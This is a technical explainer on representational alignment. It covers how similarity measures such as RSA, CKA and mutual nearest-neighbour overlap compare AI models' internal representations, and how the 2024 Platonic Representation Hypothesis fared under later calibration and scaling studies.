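# Where AI models' internal representations agree, where they differ, and what the differences may show

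## What a representation is and how two models are compared

Representational alignment is the degree to which two AI models arrange the same inputs in similar ways inside their networks. The term is unrelated to aligning AI with human values. To measure it, researchers give both models the same pictures or sentences, record the internal activity each input produces, and compare the records. Researchers began comparing AI models this way in the mid-2010s, using some tools from neuroscience, according to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). The subject drew wider attention when Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the internal representations of very different models are becoming more alike as the models become more capable.

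### Layers, vectors and the trouble with coordinates

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list, until the last layer produces the output, such as a label for a photograph or a probability for each possible next word. The numbers a layer computes are called activations, one for each artificial neuron in the layer. For a given input, they form a vector, which is the model's representation of the input at that layer. Quanta Magazine compares reading a representation to taking a snapshot of one region of a brain at one moment.

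A vector is also a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron in the layer, often many thousands. A thousand sentences give a cloud of a thousand points. Within a single model, the positions of these points carry information. For example, the point for "dog" is fairly close to the points for "pet" and "furry" and far from the point for "molasses".

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the available measures, stacks these vectors into a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. Call the tables for two models X and Y. The rows correspond, since row 7 of each table belongs to the same input, but the columns don't. One table may have 768 columns and the other 4,096. Even when the widths are equal, the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two neurons together with their connections doesn't change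 what the network computes. There is therefore no reason to expect two networks that start training from different random numbers to have the same feature in the same column.

Two models' representations can differ only by a rotation. For example, if a layer has two neurons and two inputs produce activations of (1, 0) and (0, 1), rotating both points by 45 degrees moves them to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). All four coordinates change, but the points stay the same distance apart, and adjusting the next layer's weights can undo the rotation. Subtracting one model's coordinates from the other's would therefore give a large difference that doesn't matter.

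In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue that a measure of similarity should ignore rotation, reflection, neuron order and overall scale, but should register a stretch along a single axis. The next layer can absorb any invertible linear change, even one that stretches an axis to ten times its length. But once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, a linear change can turn almost any arrangement of the points into almost any other, so a measure that ignores all such changes gives nearly everything the same score. Training is also sensitive to stretching, because gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights) makes its fastest progress along the directions in which the data vary most. They therefore treat the amount of variation along each direction as a real property of the model.

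Even rotation can matter when comparing representations. Klabunde and colleagues mention word vectors whose axes stand for scales such as "bright" to "dark", a meaning the axes lose if they are rotated. But most researchers treat the axes as arbitrary in the hidden layers of ordinary networks.

### Four measures

Researchers usually avoid comparing the mismatched columns by working out how the inputs relate to one another within each model, then comparing the two sets of relations. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described this to Quanta Magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities".

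Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is the version from neuroscience. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe a brain region or a computer model by the table of distances between its responses to a set of stimuli. Two such tables are comparable even when one comes from a brain and the other from software. Writing x and y for the two models' vectors and d for a distance,

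$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}\big(d(x_i,x_j),\,d(y_i,y_j)\big)\quad\text{over all pairs } i<j.$$

RSA lists the distance between every pair of inputs in one model, lists the distances for the same pairs in the other, and correlates the two lists. The correlation removes overall scale. Whether RSA also ignores rotation depends on the choice of distance measure, as *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) states explicitly. Straight-line (Euclidean) distance stays the same when all the points are rotated or shifted together. The original method, as Klabunde and colleagues report it, instead used the correlation between the entries of two vectors, which does change under rotation. It also compared the two lists by rank, which keeps only the order of their entries.

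Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought to the comparison of networks, starts from similarities instead of distances. First shift each cloud so that its average sits at the origin. Then fill a table K with the inner product of every pair of vectors in the first model (a number that is large when two vectors are long and point the same way), and a table L in the same manner for the second. In its common linear form,

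$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

CKA treats each table as one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it. The score runs from 0 to 1. It stays the same if the points are rotated, reflected, shifted or uniformly rescaled, or if the neurons are reordered. Stretching the points more in some directions than in others can change it, and the directions in which the points spread most affect the score most.

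CKA and RSA both count every pair of inputs, including pairs that have nothing to do with each other. Huh and colleagues give the example of an orange and Bill Gates: it may not matter exactly how similar a model makes them. They preferred a measure that looks only at close company, the mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN). For each input i, find the set N(i) of its k closest neighbours in each model. Then

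$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lvert N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)\rvert}{k},$$

where the N in front is the number of inputs. In words: count how many of an input's k neighbours the two models have in common, divide by k, and average over the inputs. Like CKA, it ignores rotation and overall scale. It also ignores how far away the neighbours are, which of them is closest, and everything beyond the k-th. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, draw the line here: mKNN compares which inputs are neighbours, while RSA and CKA depend on the numerical relations between them.

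The Jaccard version of mKNN divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two sets combined, instead of by k. If each set has two neighbours and they share one, the Jaccard score is 1/3 and the mKNN score is 1/2. Huh and colleagues define their measure with k in the denominator, but a table in their appendix describes it as intersection over union, which is the Jaccard version. Scores from different papers may therefore not be directly comparable.

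Procrustes alignment takes another route and does compare the vectors themselves, after turning one cloud to fit the other:

$$\mathrm{Procrustes}(X,Y)=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F.$$

Here Q ranges over all rotations and reflections, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The method turns or mirrors the first cloud until it lies as close as possible to the second, then measures the mismatch that remains. This mismatch is a distance, so 0 is a perfect fit and larger numbers are worse. In its plain form, Procrustes alignment ignores only rotation, reflection and neuron order. If one model's activations were all twice as large as another's, the two would count as different, so researchers often centre and rescale both clouds first. When the widths differ, they commonly pad the narrower table with columns of zeros, as *Towards Measuring Representational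 Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) does. Once the clouds are aligned, researchers can also inspect the remaining mismatch for each input separately.

All four formulas need matching rows, but the rows can hold different kinds of data. To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues use captioned pictures. Row i of one table comes from a picture, and row i of the other comes from its caption. Researchers must also choose a layer in each network and a set of inputs, and either choice can change the score.

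### Six animals

To see what happens when such a score becomes a single number, suppose that two models each place six animals along a line. Model A puts cat, dog and wolf at 0, 1 and 2, and crab, jellyfish and squid at 10, 11 and 12. Model B puts squid at 0, cat, dog and wolf at 5, 6 and 7, and jellyfish and crab at 11 and 12. With k = 2, the neighbours are as follows.

| Animal | Two nearest in model A | Two nearest in model B | Overlap |
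|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | cat, wolf | cat, wolf | 1 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 1 |
| Jellyfish | crab, squid | crab, wolf | 0.5 |
| Crab | jellyfish, squid | jellyfish, wolf | 0.5 |
| Squid | jellyfish, crab | cat, dog | 0 |

The average is 4 divided by 6, or 0.67. This is a set-level score, which measures how similarly two models treat a whole collection. The last column gives input-level scores, one per animal, and none is close to 0.67. The land animals average 1.0 and the sea animals 0.33. Two models that disagreed equally about land and sea animals could also have an average of 0.67, so the average alone can't distinguish the two cases. The sea animals' 0.33 is also below what chance would produce, since unrelated models choosing two neighbours from five candidates would share 0.4 of them on average. Corrections for chance address this kind of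 problem.

A low input-level score can result from the movement of a different input. In the example, the crab and the jellyfish lost half their overlap only because the squid had moved away from them. If we remove the squid from both models and recompute, the crab and the jellyfish each have the same two neighbours in both models, and mKNN is 1.0 for every input. It is therefore worth checking an input's neighbours before concluding that two models treat that input differently.

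The squid affects the other measures far more. On all six animals, RSA with straight-line distances gives 0.18 and linear CKA gives 0.02. Without the squid, they give 0.95 and 0.96. The squid is one or two units from the other sea animals in model A and eleven or twelve in model B, and differences that large outweigh the pairs on which the models agree. The same two arrangements therefore score 0.67, 0.18 or 0.02 depending on the formula, and the two lowest scores occur even though the other five animals form nearly the same pattern in both models.

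### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis is that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared representation as they become larger and more capable. They also propose that this representation is a statistical model of reality, meaning a model of how likely the events behind the data are to occur, separately and together. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave. The events correspond to the objects outside the cave, and pictures and sentences correspond to their shadows on the wall.

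Models that learn from the same data might grow more alike without becoming more accurate about the world, because they pick up the same quirks of that data. Comparisons between vision and language models, the main part of the 2024 experiments, are therefore especially important, since a quirk of a photo collection is less likely to appear in a body of text. Phillip Isola, the senior author, has since defended the search for common structure against Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who thinks the differences are more revealing.

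Evidence about the hypothesis can help show how closely models' representations align, whether alignment rises with capability, or which inputs it holds for. Answering one of these questions does not answer the other two.

Alignment scores depend heavily on the measure, as the squid example shows, and a score is hard to interpret without some idea of what unrelated models would score. Convergence is a rise in alignment as models become larger or more capable, so a high score alone does not establish it. Two small models may already be closely aligned, and their successors no more so. Alignment can also rise clearly but remain low, as when a score climbs from 0.05 to 0.15. You et al. add that a rise in one measure does not imply convergence in every respect, since each measure keeps some relations among the inputs and discards others.

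Both the level and the trend are usually averages over a set of inputs, so they can hide differences between those inputs. In the animal example, an older, weaker pair of models might have the same overlaps as the newer pair for the sea animals, but 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for dog, wolf and cat, which gives an average of 0.5 across all the animals. The newer pair's average is 0.67. That rise counts as convergence, but all of it comes from the land animals.

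## Studies that give one score to a whole set of inputs

The claim that capable models are converging rests largely on two experiments from 2024. Both use mKNN with k = 10 and reduce each comparison between two models to a single number.

### Seventy-eight vision models

Huh and colleagues gave 78 vision models the same 1,000 photographs of scenes from the Places-365 dataset. They measured capability separately, with the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, which tests how useful a model's representations are for tasks outside its training. For each task, they left the model unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its representations. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. They grouped the models by performance and averaged the mKNN scores within each group.

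The paper found that strong models' internal representations were more alike than those of weak models.

But the 78 models differ in much more than capability. Seventeen are vision transformers, some of them very large, and 61 are ResNets, an older design. Of the ResNets, 49 are small ResNet-18s, nearly all of them trained on one of 47 realistic or synthetic image collections. One ResNet was untrained. If the strongest group consists mostly of large transformers trained on photographs, which seems likely with this pool, some of its agreement may come from similar architecture and training images rather than from capability.

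### Pictures and captions

Comparing vision models with language models removes much of this shared background. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision transformers, and the pictures' captions to language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA). The vision models had learned by labelling photographs, filling in hidden patches, comparing images without labels, or matching pictures to captions. The researchers measured each language model's capability by how well it predicted 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text.

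To represent each caption as one vector, the researchers averaged the vectors of all its tokens, because the last token's vector alone gave no strong signal. For each picture, they used the summary vector that a vision transformer computes at each layer. They clipped unusually large activations and scaled every vector to length 1. Since nobody knew in advance which layers would correspond, they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

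The better a language model predicted text, the more closely it aligned with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to captions, aligned best with the language models, but its alignment fell after further training to label photographs. Language models that aligned more closely with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels or captions, also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

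The highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means that a picture and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. With two unrelated models, they would share about 0.1 of the ten. The score is therefore about sixteen times the chance level, but more than eight of the ten neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences.

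They also noted that their theoretical argument holds strictly only if pictures and captions carry the same information, and a caption usually leaves out most of what its picture shows. More detailed captions did align better. They hadn't seen the same convergence in robotics, and they thought systems built for one narrow purpose might never converge. Researchers also often try to build humanlike systems and favour designs that suit the available hardware, and they noted that these choices could explain some of the convergence.

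The choice of measure mattered too. CKA showed only a very weak trend, even between models trained on the same kind of data. When Huh and colleagues restricted CKA to each input's k nearest neighbours, the trend became clearer as k shrank. The 2024 evidence was therefore already mostly about close neighbours.

### Why wider models score higher by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers compute the scores. Larger models usually have more neurons in each layer, and some measures give such layers higher scores even when the two models have nothing in common.

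CKA shows how this happens. Suppose two models each represent every one of n inputs as a vector of d random numbers, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The models are unrelated, so a good score would be close to zero. CKA compares two tables, K for one model and L for the other, which hold the inner products between the model's vectors for every pair of inputs. For two different inputs, the inner product averages zero and is typically about √d in size. For an input paired with itself, it is the squared length of the vector, which is about d.

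The top of the CKA formula multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. Products for different inputs are as often negative as positive, so they roughly cancel. The n products on the diagonal are all positive and about d² each, which gives a total of about nd². On the bottom, the squared entries of each table add up on average to n(d² + 2d) on the diagonal and n(n − 1)d elsewhere, or nd(n + d + 1) in all. Leaving aside the small effect of centring,

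$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d+1)}=\frac{d}{n+d+1}.$$

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models score about 0.20 at width 256, 0.50 at width 1,024, and 0.80 at width 4,096. These scores come entirely from the diagonal of the similarity matrix, because every input is very similar to itself in any model. The wider the layer, the more the diagonal outweighs the other entries. Using more inputs lowers the chance score, since the number of inputs, n, is in the denominator.

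The inflation persists when the models have something in common. Suppose half of the variance in each model comes from a shared source and half is independent noise. CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs, but with 1,024 inputs the same arithmetic gives about 0.40 at width 256 and 0.62 at width 1,024, although the true relationship is identical. Gröger and colleagues prove that the score approaches 1 as the width grows with the number of inputs fixed.

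Real activations aren't independent random numbers, and in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy doubt that reasoning about random tables explains how trained models behave. They argue that if it did, representations of different inputs should be closer to perpendicular in wider models, but they found no such pattern across 30 models. They propose instead that a model represents an object as a sum of a few directions, one for each of its attributes. A wider layer can keep these directions nearly perpendicular, so attributes interfere less with each other and the similarity between two objects depends more on the attributes they share. If this is right, some of the extra alignment between wide models is real.

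A more general formula helps to reconcile the two views. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that when the inputs of one model are randomly re-paired, the average CKA is

$$\frac{\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}}{n-1},$$

where r is a model's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions along which its representations vary substantially. A layer of 4,096 neurons whose activations vary mainly along 50 directions has a chance score near 0.05, far below the 0.80 for random numbers. Counting neurons can therefore greatly overstate the problem. But the problem does occur in trained networks. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models of different widths within two families, always on the same 1,024 images, and the estimated chance threshold rose with the combined width of the pair (a correlation of 0.88).

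mKNN has a much lower chance level, and one that doesn't depend on width. With 1,024 inputs, each input has 1,023 possible neighbours. If model B's ten neighbours are unrelated to model A's, each of A's ten has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being among them. The expected overlap is therefore 10/1,023, or about 0.01, however many neurons the models have.

### The best of many layer pairs

The number of layers causes a separate problem. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 give 768 pairs of layers, and studies in this area often report only the highest of the resulting scores. The highest score tends to rise with the number of pairs compared, even if all the scores are due to chance.

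For example, suppose chance scores vary around 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of 100 independent scores would average about 0.250, and the highest of 1,000 about 0.265. The effect is smaller in real networks because neighbouring layers have similar scores. It also grows slowly. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected excess is at most proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. In their simulations with random layers, the highest CKA was still clearly greater for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so the two effects usually occur together.

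### Shuffling the pairs

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring the chance level directly. They keep one model's table of vectors as it is and shuffle the rows of the other, so that each picture goes with a random caption. Each model's own geometry stays exactly the same, including its width and effective dimension, and only the correspondence between the models disappears. They compute the score again, repeat the shuffle at least 200 times, and add the original score to the list. The threshold τ is the value at the 95% point of that list (the 191st of 201 scores, in order, after 200 shuffles). For a measure whose maximum is 1, the calibrated score is

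$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1.

Suppose a pair of models of width 256 has a CKA of 0.40 and a pair of width 1,024 has a CKA of 0.60. If the thresholds are close to the chance levels for random numbers, 0.20 and 0.50, the calibrated scores are about (0.40 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.25 and (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.20. The wider pair therefore has the higher raw score but the lower calibrated score. Calibration hardly changes an mKNN score of 0.16, lowering it to about 0.15, because the threshold is only slightly above 0.01.

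If a study reports the highest score among many layer pairs, it has to take the highest score from the shuffled data in the same way. Gröger and colleagues apply one shuffle to all layers of a model, find the highest score over all layer pairs, and repeat this with new shuffles. They then compare the original maximum with these shuffled maxima. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't fully work, since the result still rose with depth in their simulations.

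The method's guarantee assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If a collection contains clusters, such as many frames from the same video, the shuffling has to account for them. A score above zero on the calibrated scale means only that the pairing of pictures with captions matters to some degree. Two models could score above zero because both separate animals from buildings, even if they agree on nothing finer.

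### Convergence after calibration

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the same 1,024 picture-caption pairs and the same model families. They compared each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, giving 204 model pairs. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's rank in capability, before and after calibration. "Unbiased CKA" in the table leaves out the diagonal entries that inflate ordinary CKA.

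| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Similarity based on Procrustes alignment, calculated for a smaller group of 48 pairs, behaved like CKA and fell from 0.89 to 0.39. In another test, with video models and language models, calibrated CKA again showed no trend with capability, while mKNN rose only once the video models were large enough.

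The raw correlation of 0.86 for CKA is compatible with the "very weak" trend that Huh and colleagues reported, because a correlation measures how regular a rise is, and even a very small rise can be very regular. Gröger and colleagues describe the trend in CKA as having largely disappeared after calibration, but the calibrated correlation of 0.45 still shows a relationship, though a weaker one. Alignment itself also remained, since all 204 pairs scored above chance on both kinds of measure. Calibration weakened the evidence that CKA rises with capability, and convergence requires that rise.

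Based on these results, they propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which states that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and kinds of data, are converging on shared local neighbourhood relationships. In other words, models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not necessarily on how far apart they are or how distant groups are arranged. The name refers to Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things. The hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one, which implies it, because two models with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours.

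Their evidence that models disagree about exact distances, even between near neighbours, is weaker. They used a form of CKA that gives weight only to inputs that are extremely close together, and most pairs of models scored no better than chance. But this version of CKA treats almost every input as similar only to itself, which puts the raw scores close to 1 for any two models, so it may have had very little room to detect agreement beyond chance.

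### An objection to calibrating a maximum

Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that calibrating after taking the maximum score across pairs of layers can itself remove a trend. CKA's chance level differs between layers because their effective dimension differs. In shuffled data, the highest score will usually come from the layers with the highest chance level, but in the original data it may come from a different pair. The calibration then subtracts one pair's chance level from another pair's score.

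Suppose a small language model's best CKA with a vision model is 0.30, and the chance level is 0.10 at every layer. A larger model's best CKA is 0.40, at a layer where the chance level is also 0.10, but the chance level at another of its layers is 0.30. Calibrating each model's best score against its highest chance level gives 0.20/0.90 = 0.22 for the small model and 0.10/0.70 = 0.14 for the large one, so alignment appears to fall with size. Calibrating each best score against the chance level at the layer that produced it gives 0.22 and 0.33, so alignment appears to rise. mKNN avoids this problem because its chance level is the same at every layer.

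Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models, with the same 17 vision models and 1,024 picture–caption pairs. They measured each trend as the rank correlation between the score and the size of the language model, averaged over the vision models.

| Language model family | CKA trend, raw maximum | CKA trend, calibrated maximum |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 (7 to 30 billion parameters) | 0.68 | −0.85 |
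| BLOOMZ (0.56 to 7.1 billion) | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA (3 to 13 billion) | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia (0.07 to 6.9 billion) | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the calibration threshold tracked the highest chance level among the layers. Shi and colleagues had forecast the thresholds for every family except BLOOMZ from each model's own representations, before computing any scores for the new models. In the three families where the trend disappeared or reversed, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, where the trend persisted, the raw score grew almost four times as fast as the threshold. Shi and colleagues had predicted a drop for Pythia too, but that prediction failed.

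They also calibrated CKA at two layers chosen in advance, one halfway through each model and one at the end. At these layers, the trend had the same sign before and after calibration in all four families. They conclude that whether overall geometry converges is still an open question.

This is a good reason not to treat the loss of the CKA trend as settled, but it is weaker evidence that the trend is real. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families have only three sizes each. Three models can be ordered in six ways, so even a perfect trend has at least a one-in-six probability of arising by chance. Averaging over 17 vision models doesn't help much, because all 17 comparisons use the same three language models. Size, depth and width also increase together in these families. Calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, to −0.88, contrary to the authors' prediction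 that it would keep its sign. The order of the steps therefore can't fully explain the LLaMA-1 result.

The studies also differ on unbiased CKA, whose average chance level is zero at every layer. Gröger and colleagues found that its correlation with capability fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration, while Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed its trend by no more than 0.06 in any family. The results may differ because Gröger and colleagues pooled models from different families and ranked them by capability, while Shi and colleagues compared model sizes within each family.

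Both studies found that the trend in mKNN remains after a maximum is calibrated, so the case for convergence is stronger for close neighbours. Even this trend depends on how researchers prepare the vectors. For BLOOMZ at the middle layer, Shi and colleagues found an mKNN trend of 0.84 when they clipped large activations, as Huh and colleagues did, and −0.92 when they only scaled the vectors to length 1.

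### What the average leaves out

Calibration changes where zero lies on the scale, but the score is still an average and has the same limits as in the animal example. With 1,024 inputs and ten neighbours each, an mKNN of 0.16 means two models share about 1,640 of 10,240 neighbours. The models could share one or two neighbours for nearly every input, or all ten for 164 inputs and none for the other 860.

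Shuffling also cannot show whether a rise in the score comes from the whole collection or from a few kinds of picture, because the shuffled scores are averages over the same collection.

The average also depends on the choice of inputs, since a collection with more of the pictures that models agree about will give a higher score even if the models stay the same. Bangachev and colleagues make a related criticism of the work that followed the 2024 paper, saying that it concentrated on the model although a representation also depends on the input. When they compared language models with text-embedding models (models built to turn text into vectors) on common English words, they found higher alignment for the more frequent words.

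## Which parts of the geometry models share

Convergence holds up best after calibration when it is measured with mKNN, which compares only which inputs are among an input's closest neighbours. Two models with a rising mKNN might agree only on broad groups such as vehicles and buildings, or also on finer distinctions within them. They might also agree on which inputs are close but not on how close. Four studies from 2026 examine these possibilities, and some of their conclusions seem to contradict each other.

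### Ten neighbours among a thousand and among a million

How close an input's ten nearest neighbours are depends on the size of the set. Ten pictures are the nearest 1% in a set of 1,000 but only the nearest 0.001% in a set of 1,000,000, where the nearest 1% would be 10,000 pictures.

Suppose that one picture in a hundred shows a vehicle, and that two models both group vehicles together but share no finer structure. For a picture of a car, the smaller set contains about ten other vehicles. These are the ten nearest neighbors in both models, so the overlap is 1. The larger set contains about 10,000 other vehicles. Each model's ten nearest neighbors are in effect a separate random draw from these, so the expected overlap is 10/10,000, or 0.001, even though the models haven't changed. If k were raised to 10,000 in the larger set, the overlap would be 1 again.

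Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, including Isola's critic Alexei Efros, ran this kind of test on real models in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). They scored the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions that Huh and colleagues had used, mainly with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. They then enlarged the set of possible neighbours, first to a million Wikipedia pairs and then to 15 million pairs from LAION, a collection of captioned web pictures.

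As the collection grew from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, mKNN fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. When k was always 1% of the collection, the score stayed roughly constant. Comparisons of text with video and of text with audio showed the same pattern in collections of up to 100,000 pairs.

An item's nearest neighbour is more similar to it in a larger collection. For DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between a picture and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 among 1,024 pictures to 0.91 among a million. For OpenLLaMA, it rose from 0.50 to 0.76. In a large collection, the two models can find good matches that belong to different pictures. Koepke and colleagues give the example of a picture of a car, for which the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car.

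An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level, since ten neighbours picked at random from 15 million pairs would give an average overlap of less than one in a million. (The paper gives a ratio of about 800, which is correct for a collection of one million.) Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so an overlap near 1% shows only partial agreement, however unlikely it would be by chance.

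As the collection grows, a fixed k becomes a harder test for any two models that aren't identical, so the comparison between vision and language models needs a control. The 3-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA had the same nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of inputs at every collection size up to a million. For two sizes of DINOv2, the figure was 35% to 45%. DINOv2 and CLIP, which were trained in different ways, agreed less than these pairs, but their agreement was much more stable than agreement between vision and language models. Scores between models of the same kind fell by at most half, while the k = 1 score between vision and language models fell about fiftyfold. The score between vision and language models still fell when the researchers chose new layers for each collection size, used other models, or replaced the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 500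 words written by Google's Gemini.

Shi and colleagues argue that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, since a fixed k in a larger set compares the models over shorter distances. They measured mKNN on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs from COCO. With k = 10, the median score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the set grew. But when k was the same fraction of the set, the median scores for k = 10 and k = 100 were within 4% of each other. A score of 0.05 with k = 10 therefore means something different in a set of 1,000 than in a set of 100,000, and researchers comparing sets of different sizes should hold the fraction fixed.

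Their measurements also support the main finding of Koepke and colleagues. Each time the set doubled in size, mKNN at k = 10 fell by about a third for a typical vision–language pair, by about 14% for two vision models, and by less than 1% for two copies of the same language model trained from different random numbers. Chance agreement would halve with each doubling. The change of scale explains why the test becomes harder, but not why vision–language pairs lose so much more agreement than pairs of vision models. Vision–language pairs probably lose more because they share less of the fine detail.

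The 2024 trend, in which more capable language models aligned better with DINOv2, also depends on how many neighbours are compared. Koepke and colleagues found that, among a million pairs, the trend disappeared when they compared the 10 nearest neighbours and returned when they compared the nearest 1%. The neighbourhoods that Gröger and colleagues call local are also about 1% of the set, since they used ten neighbours among 1,024. The established trend is therefore that more capable language models agree more with DINOv2 about fairly broad groups of neighbours.

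### Missing detail or different arrangement

Vision and language models might disagree about fine distinctions only because captions leave those distinctions out. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had Gemini write increasingly long descriptions of pictures from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Longer descriptions raised the agreement between vision and language models, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

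Koepke and colleagues compared this vision–language agreement with the agreement between two models of the same kind. It was 83% to 92% as high as agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51% to 58% as high when measured by RSA. Language models given the same descriptions agreed closely with each other about the pictures within a class, with RSA of 0.94 to 0.98. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models both represent the details consistently but arrange them differently.

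CKA and RSA differ because CKA depends mostly on the few directions along which a model's vectors vary most. When the researchers kept only the top three of these directions for each of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, RSA was 0.75. Restoring the other directions lowered RSA to 0.55 but hardly changed CKA, because the top three account for about 80% of CKA's weight. Two models of the same kind largely agreed about the other directions, so those directions weren't just noise. CKA between a vision model and a language model can therefore be high even when the order of distances differs substantially between them.

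The ImageNet results are good evidence that the arrangements differ, but weaker evidence that they differ mainly within classes. Within a single class, vision–language RSA was 77% to 85% of the level for vision models. Between class averages, it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the lowest-scoring pair of vision models. By this standard, agreement was about as high within a class as between classes, and both figures were higher than the 51% to 58% for all pictures together.

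Koepke and colleagues also found a problem with mKNN itself. Most studies pair each picture with one caption, although many captions could describe it. Using a dataset with 11 generated captions for each picture, the researchers added the captions one at a time, and mKNN with k = 10 fell from 0.110 to 0.008. When they instead added generated pictures for each caption, up to 12, it fell from 0.119 to 0.012.

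RSA and CKA barely changed in either case. In the test with extra captions, RSA stayed between 0.37 and 0.40. mKNN fell in that test because a picture's other ten captions can fill all ten places in a caption's neighbourhood in the language model, while the vision model has only one copy of the picture, so its neighbours there must be other pictures. The two lists of neighbours then have little in common even if the models arrange the pictures in the same way. Koepke and colleagues treat this fall as a limitation of mKNN, and it shouldn't count as further evidence that the models disagree.

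### Comparing near and distant pairs with one measure

Comparing an mKNN of 0.16 with an RSA of 0.50 can't show whether two models agree less about nearby inputs than about the whole set, because the two measures have different scales. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) solves this problem with neighbourhood-weighted RSA, which uses the same correlation for every neighbourhood size and changes only the weight of each pair of inputs.

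They first rank all pairs of inputs by distance in each model, from the closest to the most distant. Let u be a pair's rank in the first model, v its rank in the second, and W its weight. The score is the weighted correlation between the two rankings:

$$\frac{\sum W_{ij}(u_{ij}-\bar u)(v_{ij}-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum W_{ij}(u_{ij}-\bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum W_{ij}(v_{ij}-\bar v)^2}},$$

where the bars mark weighted averages and the sums run over all pairs. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary RSA on ranks. In the simplest version, a pair has weight 1 if either input is among the other's k nearest neighbours in either model, and weight 0 otherwise. Raising k brings in more distant pairs until the score covers the whole set. A graded version instead gives every pair some weight, which shrinks smoothly as the distance grows in either model.

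Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models. Eight were encoders such as BERT, which read a whole sentence at once, two were versions of GPT-2, and six were newer Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 7 billion parameters. They gave the models 10,000 sentences from each of two collections of web text. The average score was about 0.10 in the smallest neighbourhoods, which covered 50 sentences, or 0.5% of the set. It rose to about 0.31 when neighbourhoods covered 20% of the set, and it was about 0.53 over all pairs.

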